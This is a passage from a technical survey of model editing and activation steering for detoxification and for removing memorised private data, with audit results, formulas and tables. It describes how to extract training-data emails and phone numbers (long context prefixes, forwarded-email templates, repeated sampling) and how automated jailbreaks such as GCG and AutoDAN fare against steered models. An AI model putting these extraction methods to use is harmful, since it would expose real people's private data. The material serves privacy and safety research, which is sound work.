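Lu and colleagues noticed that models edited with FT-L or WISE could answer an attack with an endless string of characters, which the classifier still marked as safe. Wang and colleagues had already acknowledged that models edited with DINM tend to repeat sentences. Dong and colleagues measured how much of the apparent success came from such output. Their February 2026 audit covers DINM and FT-M, an improved version of FT-L, on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

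Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged safety, and a separate custom program detected repetition. The program flags a reply if one token dominates it, if the same phrases make up much of it, or if it ends in a loop. It doesn't detect milder repetition or other kinds of nonsense, so it probably undercounts degeneration.

On 50 SafeEdit items, DINM with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10 training steps removed nearly all unsafe replies, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing but repetition after the edit. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable degeneration. So for most of the models, the drop in unsafe replies was largely what Dong and colleagues call pseudo-detoxification.

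Lowering the learning rate or using fewer steps did not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, each with 1 to 15 steps. With high rates, Mistral-7B gave almost no unsafe replies but repeated itself heavily. With low rates, more steps gradually reduced unsafe replies and increased repetition, until both levelled off with many unsafe replies remaining. The other models behaved similarly under both methods, except that Qwen2-7B degenerated only under FT-M.

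For the remaining tests, the researchers used the settings that gave the fewest failures for each combination of model and method, counting both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures. The results therefore show the methods close to their best.

#### Ten edits in a row

A deployed model would need protection against many attacks. Dong and colleagues chose ten at random and used DINM to edit the model against each in turn, with each edit building on the last. After every edit, they tested the model on all ten attacks. If the protection accumulates, failures should fall steadily.

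That happened only with Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive. Ministral-8B did not, but its edits interfered with each other and unsafe replies increased. Qwen2-7B improved at first, even on attacks that DINM had not yet covered, but got worse after more than eight edits.

The experiment used only one order of edits. Dong and colleagues reply that a robust method should not depend on the order. With ten test items, one or two extra failures could be due to chance, but chance can't explain the severe repetition in three of the six models.

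#### Nine languages

The audit also tested models in English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. Gemini translated 100 items, 60 from SafeEdit and 40 from another safety dataset. The researchers first edited and tested each model in the same language, then edited it in English and tested it in the others.

Only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently in both experiments. On the other models, its effect weakened, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and the edit sometimes made the model less safe. Even the English results differed from those on the 50 items the researchers had used for tuning. Dong and colleagues take this as further evidence that success depends on the particular test data.

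Exact counts are published for Qwen2-7B in English and Chinese. The table shows how many of 100 replies Gemini judged unsafe, with the verdict of two human annotators in brackets.

| Language of test | Language of edit | Before | After DINM | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 84 (88) | 7 (3) | 31 (29) |
| Chinese | Chinese | 86 (90) | 5 (3) | 82 (82) |
| Chinese | English | 86 (90) | 3 (2) | 41 (41) |

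Dong and colleagues conclude that FT-M shows little sign of transfer between languages. Yet on Qwen2-7B, FT-M edits in English halved the number of unsafe replies in Chinese, while edits in Chinese hardly helped. The drop may not be a real improvement, because FT-M can make this model repeat itself and the counts exclude repetition.

### Steering without training

The closest counterpart for representation methods is the April 2026 study by Si and colleagues, who tested steering, prompts and changes to decoding on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They didn't test parameter editing in these experiments, so the results can't show which family works better.

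The comparison covered two steering methods, each in two versions. CAA (Contrastive Activation Addition) adds a difference-of-means vector at one layer. One version used a refusal vector, and the other used a sycophancy vector meant to make the model more truthful. SEA (Spectral Editing of Activations) projects activations towards those on good examples and away from those on bad ones. One version targeted truthfulness, and the other targeted social bias.

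In the table, refusals are the percentage of HarmBench requests to which the model replied with a typical refusal phrase. BBQ tests whether stereotypes influence a model's answers, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Model and steering | Refusals (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | BBQ (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 67.5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
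| CAA, refusal | 75.0 | 45.0 | 80.2 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| CAA, sycophancy | 79.0 | 47.6 | 68.7 | 1.7 | 55.6 |
| SEA, truthfulness | 67.0 | 48.3 | 86.1 | 7.9 | 55.7 |
| SEA, bias | 51.0 | 41.9 | 89.3 | 5.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 90.5 | 30.7 | 83.7 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| CAA, refusal | 85.5 | 29.7 | 79.2 | 6.8 | 45.4 |
| CAA, sycophancy | 99.0 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 4.8 | 45.4 |
| SEA, truthfulness | 90.5 | 30.6 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 44.2 |
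| SEA, bias | 7.0 | 33.0 | 72.6 | 1.0 | 46.5 |

The refusal vector increased refusals on Mistral but reduced them on Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced them on the 70-billion-parameter version, from 88.0% to 84.0%. The sycophancy vector increased refusals on all four models, although that was not its purpose, and it damaged conversation more than the other CAA version did. A plain safety prompt raised Mistral's refusals to 90.0%, more than any steering method. It also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous from 9% to 23%, compared with 19% for the refusal vector.

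Steering was more effective against attack prompts, at least on Mistral. There the refusal vector cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack, from 78% to 39%, and that of AutoDAN, another automated attack, from 76% to 10.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 58% to 49.5%, but AutoDAN's rose from 71% to 77%.

Si and colleagues' results only weakly support their recommendation of internal methods for improving truthfulness and reducing bias. The sycophancy vector raised TruthfulQA scores by two to three points on three of the four models, and the bias version of SEA improved BBQ scores only on the two older models. ROSE, which lowers the probability of words that a deliberately bad prompt would encourage, beat every steering method on TruthfulQA in all four models. Si and colleagues also tested eight combinations of steering with prompts and decoding methods on LLaMA2-7B,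 and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias together.

Steering added little computation. With the refusal vector, LLaMA2-7B took 10.8 seconds per reply instead of 8.6, but its replies were about a quarter longer, so the time per token barely changed.

The loss of utility appeared in conversation but not in multiple-choice tests, so a study that used only MMLU would have missed it. CAA left the MMLU score unchanged on three of the four models, including one whose MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 1.7.

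### What classifier scores can show

A good classifier can tell whether a coherent reply is harmful. SafeEdit's own classifier is about 97% accurate, and Gemini's labels matched the annotators' at least 95% of the time in the audit. But the annotators checked only Qwen2-7B, the model that degenerated least, so the audit provides little evidence of how accurately Gemini classifies broken text. Small classification errors also matter more as an edit improves. After DINM edits in English, Gemini labeled seven replies unsafe and the annotators labeled three, a gap as large as the differences between many competing methods.

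Harm classifiers score repetitive text as safe. The phrase matching that Si and colleagues used has the opposite flaw, because it counts any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. When they applied the truthfulness version of SEA to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, refusals fell from 88% to zero, but the model's MT-Bench score was 1.0, so it had probably stopped writing usable text rather than become very dangerous. SafeEdit's classifier would probably have given the same model a high safety score.

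Both scorers can miss subtler damage. Wang, Yue and colleagues asked LLaMA2-7B to continue a sentence in which a feminist berates a man in public, "calling him a". The original model wrote "sexist pig". At the highest strength tested, the edited model wrote "suffering male artist", which is not toxic but makes little sense in the sentence.

A fair comparison of the two families would test a tuned weight edit and a tuned steering method on the same model and prompts. It would count harmful replies, degenerate replies and needless refusals separately, and it would measure needless refusals using free-form answers to harmless requests. None of these studies does all of that.

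## Extraction tests on memorised private data

A program can score leaks of private data by exact matching, so the hard parts are choosing the prompts and knowing which strings are real.

### Counting leaks

Ruzzetti and colleagues used two kinds of attack from earlier work. A memorisation attack gives the model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that come just before the private item in its training data. An association attack gives it only the person's name, in a template such as "the email address of John Brown is". In both cases the model generates 100 tokens by greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token, and the attack succeeds if the private item appears among them.

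The attacks targeted GPT-J and two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text. The test data came from the Pile and consisted of 3,333 email addresses from the Enron corpus (a public archive of one company's emails), 4,503 telephone numbers and 4,550 web addresses. A web address can contain login or session details, though it isn't personal data in itself.

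Access to the training data matters because models also write plausible but wrong email addresses. With 200 tokens of context, GPT-J wrote 2,951 addresses, and 537 of them (18.2%) matched the text of the Pile, its training set. Someone without the Pile could not have told those 537 from the other 2,414. Searching the web for each address would miss any that appear only in the training data, and so would underestimate the leak.

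This requirement limits which models researchers can test, since few developers publish their training data. Researchers can instead fine-tune a model on private records, but Deeb and Roger warn that this can make a removal method look more robust than it is.

The number of addresses extracted also depends on how much the attacker knows. GPT-J leaked 353 email addresses with 50 tokens of context, 476 with 100 and 537 with 200. The best of the four name templates, which imitates the header of a forwarded email, extracted 68, while the plain sentence about John Brown's address extracted 5. Larger models leaked more. With 200 tokens of context, GPT-Neo 1.3B leaked 179 addresses and GPT-Neo 2.7B leaked 286.

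### Switching off private neurons

*DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for this problem, which finds the neurons most closely tied to private text and sets their activations to zero. If a neuron is one unit of a feed-forward block, with coefficient mᵢ, then setting mᵢ to zero for every input has the same effect as deleting the value vector vᵢ. The method can therefore be classed as either representation editing or parameter editing.

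Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, criticise neuron-level methods in general because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can also remove harmless abilities. They cite a 2024 method that learned which neurons to switch off. It reduced leakage but made the model somewhat less useful.

### How PME spreads an edit over the layers

Ruzzetti and colleagues call their own method PME (Private Memorization Editing). It edits associations instead of switching off neurons, and it works on passages that the model has memorised word for word. For each private item, it proceeds as follows:

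1. Run the model on the 200 tokens that precede the item in the training data. At the last token, record the residual stream xₗ after each layer l, and call the final one x_L.
2. Use gradient descent to find a vector x* that, in place of x_L, makes the model write a dummy such as mail@domain.com.
3. Compute pₗ = (xₗ · x_L)/‖x_L‖² for each layer before the last, which measures how far the stream has already moved towards its final value. Divide each pₗ by the sum of them all to get shares wₗ that add up to 1.
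4. In each layer, make wₗx* the new value for the key that the prompt produces, and calculate the weight change with the MEMIT formula.

Suppose a model has three layers, and the stream is (1, 0) after the first, (2, 1) after the second and (4, 0) after the third. Then p₁ = 4/16 = 0.25 and p₂ = 8/16 = 0.5, so the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. If x* is (0, 3), the first layer's new value is (0, 1) and the second layer's is (0, 2), which add up to x*.

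In this example, the second layer's share is twice the first layer's, although the vectors they added, (1, 1) and (1, 0), have the same projection onto (4, 0). This quirk arises because pₗ uses the running total, so each layer's share includes what earlier layers added. The sum also leaves out the attention blocks, although Ruzzetti and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo 2.7B these contributed about as much as the feed-forward blocks in the first 20 layers.

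In a test meant to support the calculated shares, a single constant replaced the share for every layer of GPT-J. As the constant rose from 0.2 to 5, the similarity between the edited and original models' continuations of ordinary book passages fell from 0.90 to 0.66 (measured by BLEU, with a maximum of 1). But GPT-J has 28 layers, so an equal split would give each a share of about 0.04, far below the smallest constant tested. The experiment therefore shows that large shares do damage, but not that calculated shares work better than equal ones.

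### PME, MEMIT and GRACE on the same leaks

Ruzzetti and colleagues compared PME with two methods described earlier, MEMIT and the codebook method GRACE, and with DeMem, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to paraphrase rather than recite. They gave every method the 200-token prompts and then attacked the edited models with shorter prompts as well. MEMIT needs a subject, so they used the name of the person mentioned closest to the private item. The table shows the number of leaks from GPT-J, with each kind of data edited separately.

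| Private item and prompt length | Before | PME | MEMIT | GRACE | DeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, 50 tokens | 353 | 1 | 1 | 313 | 25 |
| Email, 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 33 |
| Telephone, 50 tokens | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Telephone, 200 tokens | 161 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Web address, 50 tokens | 112 | 2 | 39 | 112 | 9 |
| Web address, 200 tokens | 168 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 |

PME and MEMIT did equally well on email addresses, and MEMIT did slightly better on telephone numbers. PME's advantage in removing leaks comes from web addresses. The choice of subject may explain this, since the nearest name in a web page is often only loosely related to the link that follows.

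PME also disturbed the model less than MEMIT or DeMem did. After the telephone-number edits, the similarity between the edited and original models' continuations of book passages was 0.95 with PME, 0.86 with MEMIT and 0.73 with DeMem. PME and MEMIT scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, but DeMem scored clearly worse.

#### Why GRACE failed on shorter prompts

GRACE nearly eliminated the leaks under the prompts used for editing, but most remained under shorter prompts. It had no effect under the name templates, the best of which still extracted 68 email addresses.

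GRACE works as a lookup, applying an edit only when an activation falls within a set radius of a saved key. When the attacker supplies only the last 50 tokens of a passage instead of all 200, the activation at the final token changes, apparently by enough to fall outside that radius. GRACE's similarity scores are near-perfect, at 0.99 to 1.00, for the same reason, since an edit that almost never applies has little effect on ordinary text.

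The result is weak evidence about activation steering in general. A steering vector added at every token doesn't depend on matching a saved prompt, so it can't fail in this way. A larger radius might also have covered the shorter prompts.

#### Editing everything at once

Ruzzetti and colleagues then edited all the leaked items in GPT-J together. They report 2,655 leaks before the edit, 5 after PME and 20 after MEMIT. Their breakdown by data type adds up to only 2,179 before the edit, though it matches the two later figures. Both totals count an item up to three times, once for each prompt length. The most that leaked at any one length was 866. Under the name templates, leaks fell from 114 to 0 with PME and 3 with MEMIT.

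The larger edit harmed MEMIT's output more than PME's. Similarity on book passages was 0.81 after MEMIT and 0.90 after PME. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, rising from 10.88 to 10.93 after MEMIT and to 10.89 after PME.

Removing some memorised items can expose others that the model did not previously output. Ruzzetti and colleagues therefore looked for private items that the edited model produced correctly but the original model did not. They found none after PME and at most four at any prompt length after MEMIT.

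These are strong results for parameter editing, but they depend on the engineer having the exact passage that contains the private item. A person who asks a company to erase her data will usually supply her name and perhaps her address, so someone must then find every passage in the training data where they occur. Ruzzetti and colleagues suggest that attacks which infer what a model was trained on could help when the data is closed, but did not test this.

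### Email addresses as a direction in the activations

Representation methods usually start from what private items have in common. Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B and Llama2-7B on the Enron emails, then tried to suppress the features and directions the models use for email addresses in general. They combined 3,300 names with the same four templates Ruzzetti and colleagues used for email, which gave 13,200 prompts. The untreated Gemma model gave the right address for 5.15% of them, or about 680.

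PrivacyScalpel applies its changes through a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. For an activation a, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b)), and then the reconstruction â = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Frikha and colleagues used 65,536 features, with at most 512 active at once. They trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens to make its output â close to its input a.

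The experiments tested two kinds of intervention, ablation and steering, both applied only at the latest token as the model writes. Ablation ranks the autoencoder's features by how active they are while the model processes email addresses in 1,538 Enron passages, then sets the top ones to zero. Steering adds a vector to the active features. The vector comes either from a probe that separates texts with and without email addresses, or from the difference between the averages of those two groups. The experiments also applied each intervention directly to the model's activations, without the autoencoder. The table gives results for Gemma2-2B, with utility measured as average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.

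| Intervention | Leaks, with autoencoder (%) | Utility (%) | Leaks, without (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15 | 58.5 | 5.15 | 58.8 |
| Ablation, 1,000 features or neurons | 0.03 | 58.3 | 2.83 | 58.1 |
| Ablation, 2,000 | 0.01 | 58.1 | 0.01 | 55.4 |
| Probe direction, α = −300 | 0.0 | 58.0 | 0.02 | 56.7 |
| Probe on the top features only, α = −300 | 0.0 | 58.2 | 0.03 | 58.1 |
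| Difference of means, α = −200 | 0.0 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 57.3 |

Leakage fell to zero, while utility dropped by less than one point. Frikha and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder consistently improves the balance between leakage and utility. Their figures support this for ablation and probe directions, but for the difference of means, the plain activations suppressed leakage equally well and kept utility slightly higher. Ablation also needed very little data. Removing 1,000 features still cut leakage to 0.05% with only 1% of the passages, or about 15.

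The evidence for choosing layer 9 is weaker. A probe for email addresses was most accurate there, at 94.7%, but its accuracy was at least 91.5% at every layer. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without changing any features, lowered leakage from 5.15% to 3.27% at layer 20 but did not change it at layer 9. Frikha and colleagues take this as a sign that layer 9 holds the private information in its clearest form, but a less accurate reconstruction at layer 20 would produce the same pattern.

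Suppressing a direction shared by all email addresses is different from making a model forget particular people. The interventions worked on new people, whose addresses did not appear in the data used to develop them. This is useful if an operator wants a model never to write an email address, but it gives no reason to think the method could remove one person's address and keep a company's public contact address. The multiple-choice tests of reasoning and science could not detect the loss of a public address, since none of their answers is an email address.

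These percentages are not comparable with the figures for PME because the models differ and Frikha and colleagues used only name prompts, which extracted far less from GPT-J than passages from its training data did. They also did not test any weight edits.

### Random features as a control

Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, give a reason to be cautious about any claim to have found the right direction. They asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known books and steered it with autoencoder features picked at random from about 131,000 per layer. Across 100 trials, they also varied the layer and set the strength between −100 and 100.

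Strengths beyond about 50 in either direction sharply reduced the overlap between the model's answer and the real opening. No particular feature stood out. Two features with no connection to memorisation stopped the model from reciting the text. One, for Shakespearean phrases, turned the start of *Harry Potter* into mock-Elizabethan verse, and the other, for cats, made the model write about the phrase "meow".

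Verbatim recall requires the model to get a long run of tokens right, so almost any large disturbance can break it. Steering also raised perplexity to an average of 1.9 times the original model's and made paraphrases of news sentences less accurate, with the largest drop from steering at layer 9 and the smallest at layer 31.

A study of steering for privacy therefore needs a comparison with random directions of equal size, which Frikha and colleagues don't report. The small losses in utility they report make a general breakdown of the model unlikely, but don't show how much the choice of features matters. The books are also an imperfect substitute for private data, because famous opening lines probably occur many times in the training text, while an employee's telephone number may occur once.

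### Gated subspace steering

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, try to restrict steering to the moments when the model is reciting. They compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question, such as an early checkpoint of the same model. For each token x_t, they calculate

ω_t = log p_model(x_t) − log p_reference(x_t)

where both probabilities take the preceding tokens into account. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models expect "is", so ω is close to zero there. If the model gives a digit a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, ω is log 9, or about 2.2. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal. A high value can also come from legitimate learning, so it marks a candidate for correction and doesn't prove that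 the token is memorised.

The method needs the reference model only during preparation. At one layer, Zhang and colleagues collect the activations h at positions where ω is positive, along with the gradients g, which show how changes in h would alter the probability of the memorised text. They combine these into the matrix M = Σhgᵀ, then choose two directions that maximise uᵀMv, a probe u that detects recitation and a steer v that interrupts it.

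Without a further condition, u might respond strongly to everything. They therefore fix its average squared response on ordinary positions at 1, using a matrix C that averages hhᵀ over those positions, with a small constant added to its diagonal. This C plays a similar part to the C in MEMIT. If C = LLᵀ, the best directions come from the singular value decomposition of L⁻¹M, so no training is necessary. While the model runs, the intervention is

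h′ = h − β(u·h)v if |u·h| > ε, and h′ = h otherwise

Suppose u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), β = 0.5 and the threshold ε = 2. The activation (3, 4) gives a probe response of 3, which is above the threshold, so it becomes (3, 2.5). The activation (1, 4) gives a response of 1 and is unchanged. Projection, by contrast, measures and changes the activation along the same direction. Like the gates described earlier, the threshold has no exact equivalent in the existing weights. In tests on a small model, applying the correction only above the threshold kept perplexity 2.4 to 4.1 points lower than applying it everywhere.

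#### Results against other methods

Zhang and colleagues tested extraction on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, by giving each model 32 tokens of a memorised passage and checking whether it reproduced the next 40 exactly. They used a variant of the method that skips the condition on C and corrects only in proportion to how far the response exceeds the threshold. Exact reproduction fell from 52.9% to 6.9% for Pythia-2.8B and from 89.3% to 7.0% for Pythia-6.9B, but perplexity rose substantially, by 30% and 50% respectively. Balanced Subnet, a method that suppresses weights linked to the memorised text, reduced exact reproduction to 5.9% in the smaller model but raised its perplexity more, by 45%.

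Two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, were also fine-tuned on maths problems (GSM8K) and conversations (UltraChat), and each method was tested at several strengths. The table gives the largest reduction in memorised output that each method achieved while keeping at least 90% of the model's utility.

| Method | What it changes | Llama, maths (%) | Qwen, maths (%) | Llama, conversation (%) | Qwen, conversation (%) |
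|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (trains against the text) | Weights | 4.5 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 3.3 |
| NPO (a more stable form of this) | Weights | 2.2 | 6.9 | 88.8 | 71.5 |
| Task vector | Weights | 25.1 | 25.4 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| ROME | Weights | 7.8 | 14.5 | 38.0 | 8.6 |
| MEMIT | Weights | 2.2 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Gated subspace steering | Activations | 33.5 | 35.2 | 48.0 | 51.4 |

Gated steering beat both knowledge edits in every column and came first on maths, but NPO and task vectors removed much more than gated steering on conversations. MEMIT did poorly here, although it removed email addresses from GPT-J almost perfectly. The most likely reason is that an email address follows a particular name in a particular passage, which suits an edit that links one key to one value, while a memorised solution to a maths problem has no obvious subject and runs over many tokens.

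#### Invented customer records

The test closest to the privacy problem used 100 invented customer records, each with an email address, a telephone number and an account number. Zhang and colleagues mixed one, three or eight copies of each record into 1,000 maths problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. They then prompted the model for each record with the same request used in training, and counted a full leak when all three details appeared.

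| Copies of each record | Strength β | Full record leaked (%) | Email leaked (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 2 | 59.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 34.0 |
| 3 | None | 77 | 86 | 61.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 59 | 73 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 22.0 |
| 8 | None | 100 | 100 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 58.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 84 | 100 | 47.3 |

With three copies, the stronger correction almost stopped the leaks but cut the model's maths accuracy by nearly two thirds. With eight copies, the model lost accuracy and still leaked every email address. With one copy, there was almost nothing to suppress, yet accuracy fell by more than 25 points. In these runs, the gate was active at only about 6% to 10% of positions at the higher strength, so a few misplaced corrections can evidently make a multi-step calculation fail.

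Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter gate that intervenes only from the second consecutive token above the threshold. With three copies and β = 10, accuracy recovered to 46.7%, but full leaks rose to 35%.

The method did work when requests were reworded, whereas GRACE failed. With three copies, four differently worded requests for the whole record each extracted 77% to 79% of the records before steering, and at most 1% at β = 10.

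No other method was tested on these records, so the poor balance may reflect the difficulty of the test as much as the limits of steering. The model was fine-tuned on the maths problems and the records in the same round, which probably makes them hard to separate. Unlike K-Bench, the test also had no group of customers whose details the model should keep, so it couldn't measure whether the method distinguishes one person from another. Steering for many separate identities at once is also difficult.

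### Private information in the prompt

SALT (Steering Activations towards Leakage-free Thinking), a 2025 method, addresses leaks of private data from the prompt rather than memorised data. An assistant given a user's medical or financial details may repeat them in the reasoning it writes before its answer, even when the task doesn't call for them. SALT steers the activations during that reasoning to make such disclosures less likely.

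These details come from the conversation, so an extraction test based on the training data cannot detect whether the model leaks them. The appropriate test puts the details in the prompt and checks whether they appear in the model's reasoning. Success with SALT is therefore not evidence that steering can suppress memorised data, and a model successfully edited with PME can still leak what users type.

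### What exact matching misses

Nearly all these tests let the model answer each prompt once, choosing the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). Ruzzetti and colleagues found that beam search, which compares several candidate replies, extracted about as much as greedy decoding (515 email addresses instead of 537), but they left repeated attempts for later work. Repeated attempts could matter a great deal after an edit. If a model's most likely reply is the dummy number but it gives the true number in 5% of sampled replies, a greedy test records no leak. An attacker who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing the true number at least once.

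A test that finds no leaks also leaves some risk. Zhang and colleagues point out that if none of N independent items leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/N) at the 95% confidence level. For the 3,300 names in the PrivacyScalpel test, that is about 0.1%. This bound assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker who finds a better prompt.

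Exact matching also ignores near misses. A telephone number with one wrong digit is not counted as a leak, although an attacker could try the remaining possibilities in minutes.

The largest gap is private facts with no fixed format. Someone's illness, debts or affair can be described in many different ways in a training text, so a program can't find them by searching for one string. Ruzzetti and colleagues acknowledge that PME can't handle such secrets, and neither can model editing in general or cleaning the training data. PME needs a definite item to replace and a harmless dummy of the same type, such as mail@domain.com for an email address, but there is no such dummy for "had a miscarriage in March".

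Suppressing the exact wording of a memorised passage may make a model more likely to reveal its meaning in different words. When Zhang and colleagues steered Pythia-2.8B weakly, exact reproduction fell from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being identical rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. At the highest strength, exact reproduction fell to 4.6% and the share of close outputs to 19.8%. The researchers measured closeness with an automatic similarity score, which does not distinguish remembered passages from reasonable guesses based on the prompt.

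## Hyperparameter sweeps and why settings do not carry over

Activation steering requires choosing at least a layer and a strength, and values that work for one model or one kind of text often fail for another. Engineers usually choose them with a sweep, in which they generate replies with each combination in a grid of layers and strengths, score the replies and keep the combination that scored best.

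Many combinations on such a grid achieve little. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards concepts such as sentiment and counted how often the steered reply scored higher for the concept than the original reply. With the best setting, the steered reply scored higher on 82% of prompts for sentiment and 74% for political leaning. With the median setting, it did so on only 38% to 52% of prompts, depending on the design choice under study, even though the researchers had dropped the most extreme steering strengths.

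### The best layer depends on the concept

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, steered three models towards 20 concepts, such as apathy. The best depth for steering varied by concept and by model. In the Gemma tests by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, conceptors outperformed vector addition by the most in layers 3 to 10 for sentiment and in layers 15 to 24 for political leaning.

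This is probably because a model builds up its interpretation of a text gradually. An early layer may not yet have combined the words of an insult into their overall meaning, and few later blocks can act on a change made in a very late layer.

Researchers who use one layer for every concept can wrongly conclude that a concept is hard to steer when they have only chosen a bad layer for it. The feature subtraction test in the Model Surgery comparison may have this flaw.

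### The same strength has different effects

A fixed strength that works for one input can be wrong for another, even in the same layer of the same model. If (1, 0) is the toxicity direction, subtracting 3 along it turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4), which removes the concept. The same subtraction turns the mildly toxic (1, 4) into (−2, 4), well past neutral. A strength of 1 would suit (1, 4) but leave (3, 4) at (2, 4), still fairly toxic. Projection avoids the overshoot, but the engineer still has to choose the layer and the direction.

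Activations also differ in length between layers and models. Adding a vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 10 by half its length, but one of length 100 by only a twentieth. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this ratio in an audit of 17 models. Across five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, an unscaled difference-of-means vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the activation it changed, with no steady trend with model size.

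The gap can be much larger when the vectors come from different methods. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered models with difference-of-means vectors and with directions from a trained probe. On Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe directions needed about 20 times the strength of the difference-of-means vectors for a similar effect. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the probe directions worked at less than a twentieth of the strength they needed on the other two models.

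Wu and colleagues correct for length by expressing the strength as a fraction c of the activation:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation in every model. This makes strengths comparable across models, but the strength and layer still have to be chosen. The table gives the share of concepts that passed a strict test. With Tokyo as the control for Paris, for example, the Paris vector had to make the model favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither.

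| Qwen3 model | Fixed layer (two thirds of the way up) and c = 1 (%) | Layer and c chosen on other concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50 | 71 |
| 1.7B | 88 | 100 |
| 4B | 25 | 79 |
| 8B | 50 | 79 |
| 14B | 25 | 75 |

The two columns come from different procedures, so only their broad patterns can be compared. With fixed settings, the results vary erratically and could suggest that larger models are harder to steer. When the settings were tuned, the effect was significant at every model size and showed no clear trend.

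The right-hand column is also evidence that some settings carry over. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using part of their 24 concepts and tested them on the rest, and the chosen layer was about 80% of the way through every model. The test measured only the probabilities of particular words, not the quality of whole replies. Steering also worked better for cities, people and objects than for abstract ideas, and toxicity is closer to an abstract idea.

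### Why stronger steering stops working

Raising the steering strength does not simply produce more of the same effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain why in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, using a simplified language model. The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to score every possible next token. They assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly, that every token belongs to one concept, and that each context contains only one concept.

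Under these assumptions, steering with a difference-of-means vector changes the probability of a token z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z)e^{αM(z)} / Σ p(z′)e^{αM(z′)}

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. M(z), the token's log-odds, measures how much more likely z is after the positive example texts than after the negative ones, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the examples.

Suppose the prompt is "Your plan is", the vector points towards politeness, and only three tokens can follow.

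| Strength α | "stupid", M = 0 (%) | "unwise", M = 2 (%) | "kind", M = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 41 |
| 3 | 1 | 31 | 69 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

At α = 2 the model rarely produces the insult, and its most likely word still makes sense. At α = 5 it nearly always writes "kind", whether or not the word fits. As α increases, a token's probability rises while its M is above the current average and falls once the average overtakes it. The average also rises with α, so tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability, those with the lowest keep losing it, and the rest gain it and then lose it.

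The peak also depends on the prompt. In the example, "unwise" peaks at α ≈ 1.7. With a prompt that started the three tokens at 50%, 40% and 10%, it would peak at about 0.8. No single strength is best for both prompts, even with the same vector and model.

#### The cost of a small push

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate the damage to general performance, measured by cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in training. For small α, the increase is approximately

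½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds over the tokens the model might write next, averaged over contexts. For the prompt above, the variance is about 0.41, so the loss rises by about 0.002 at α = 0.1 and 0.008 at α = 0.2. Doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. The formula has no term proportional to α itself, so within this model any steering, however weak, makes predictions slightly worse on average.

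#### The upper limit

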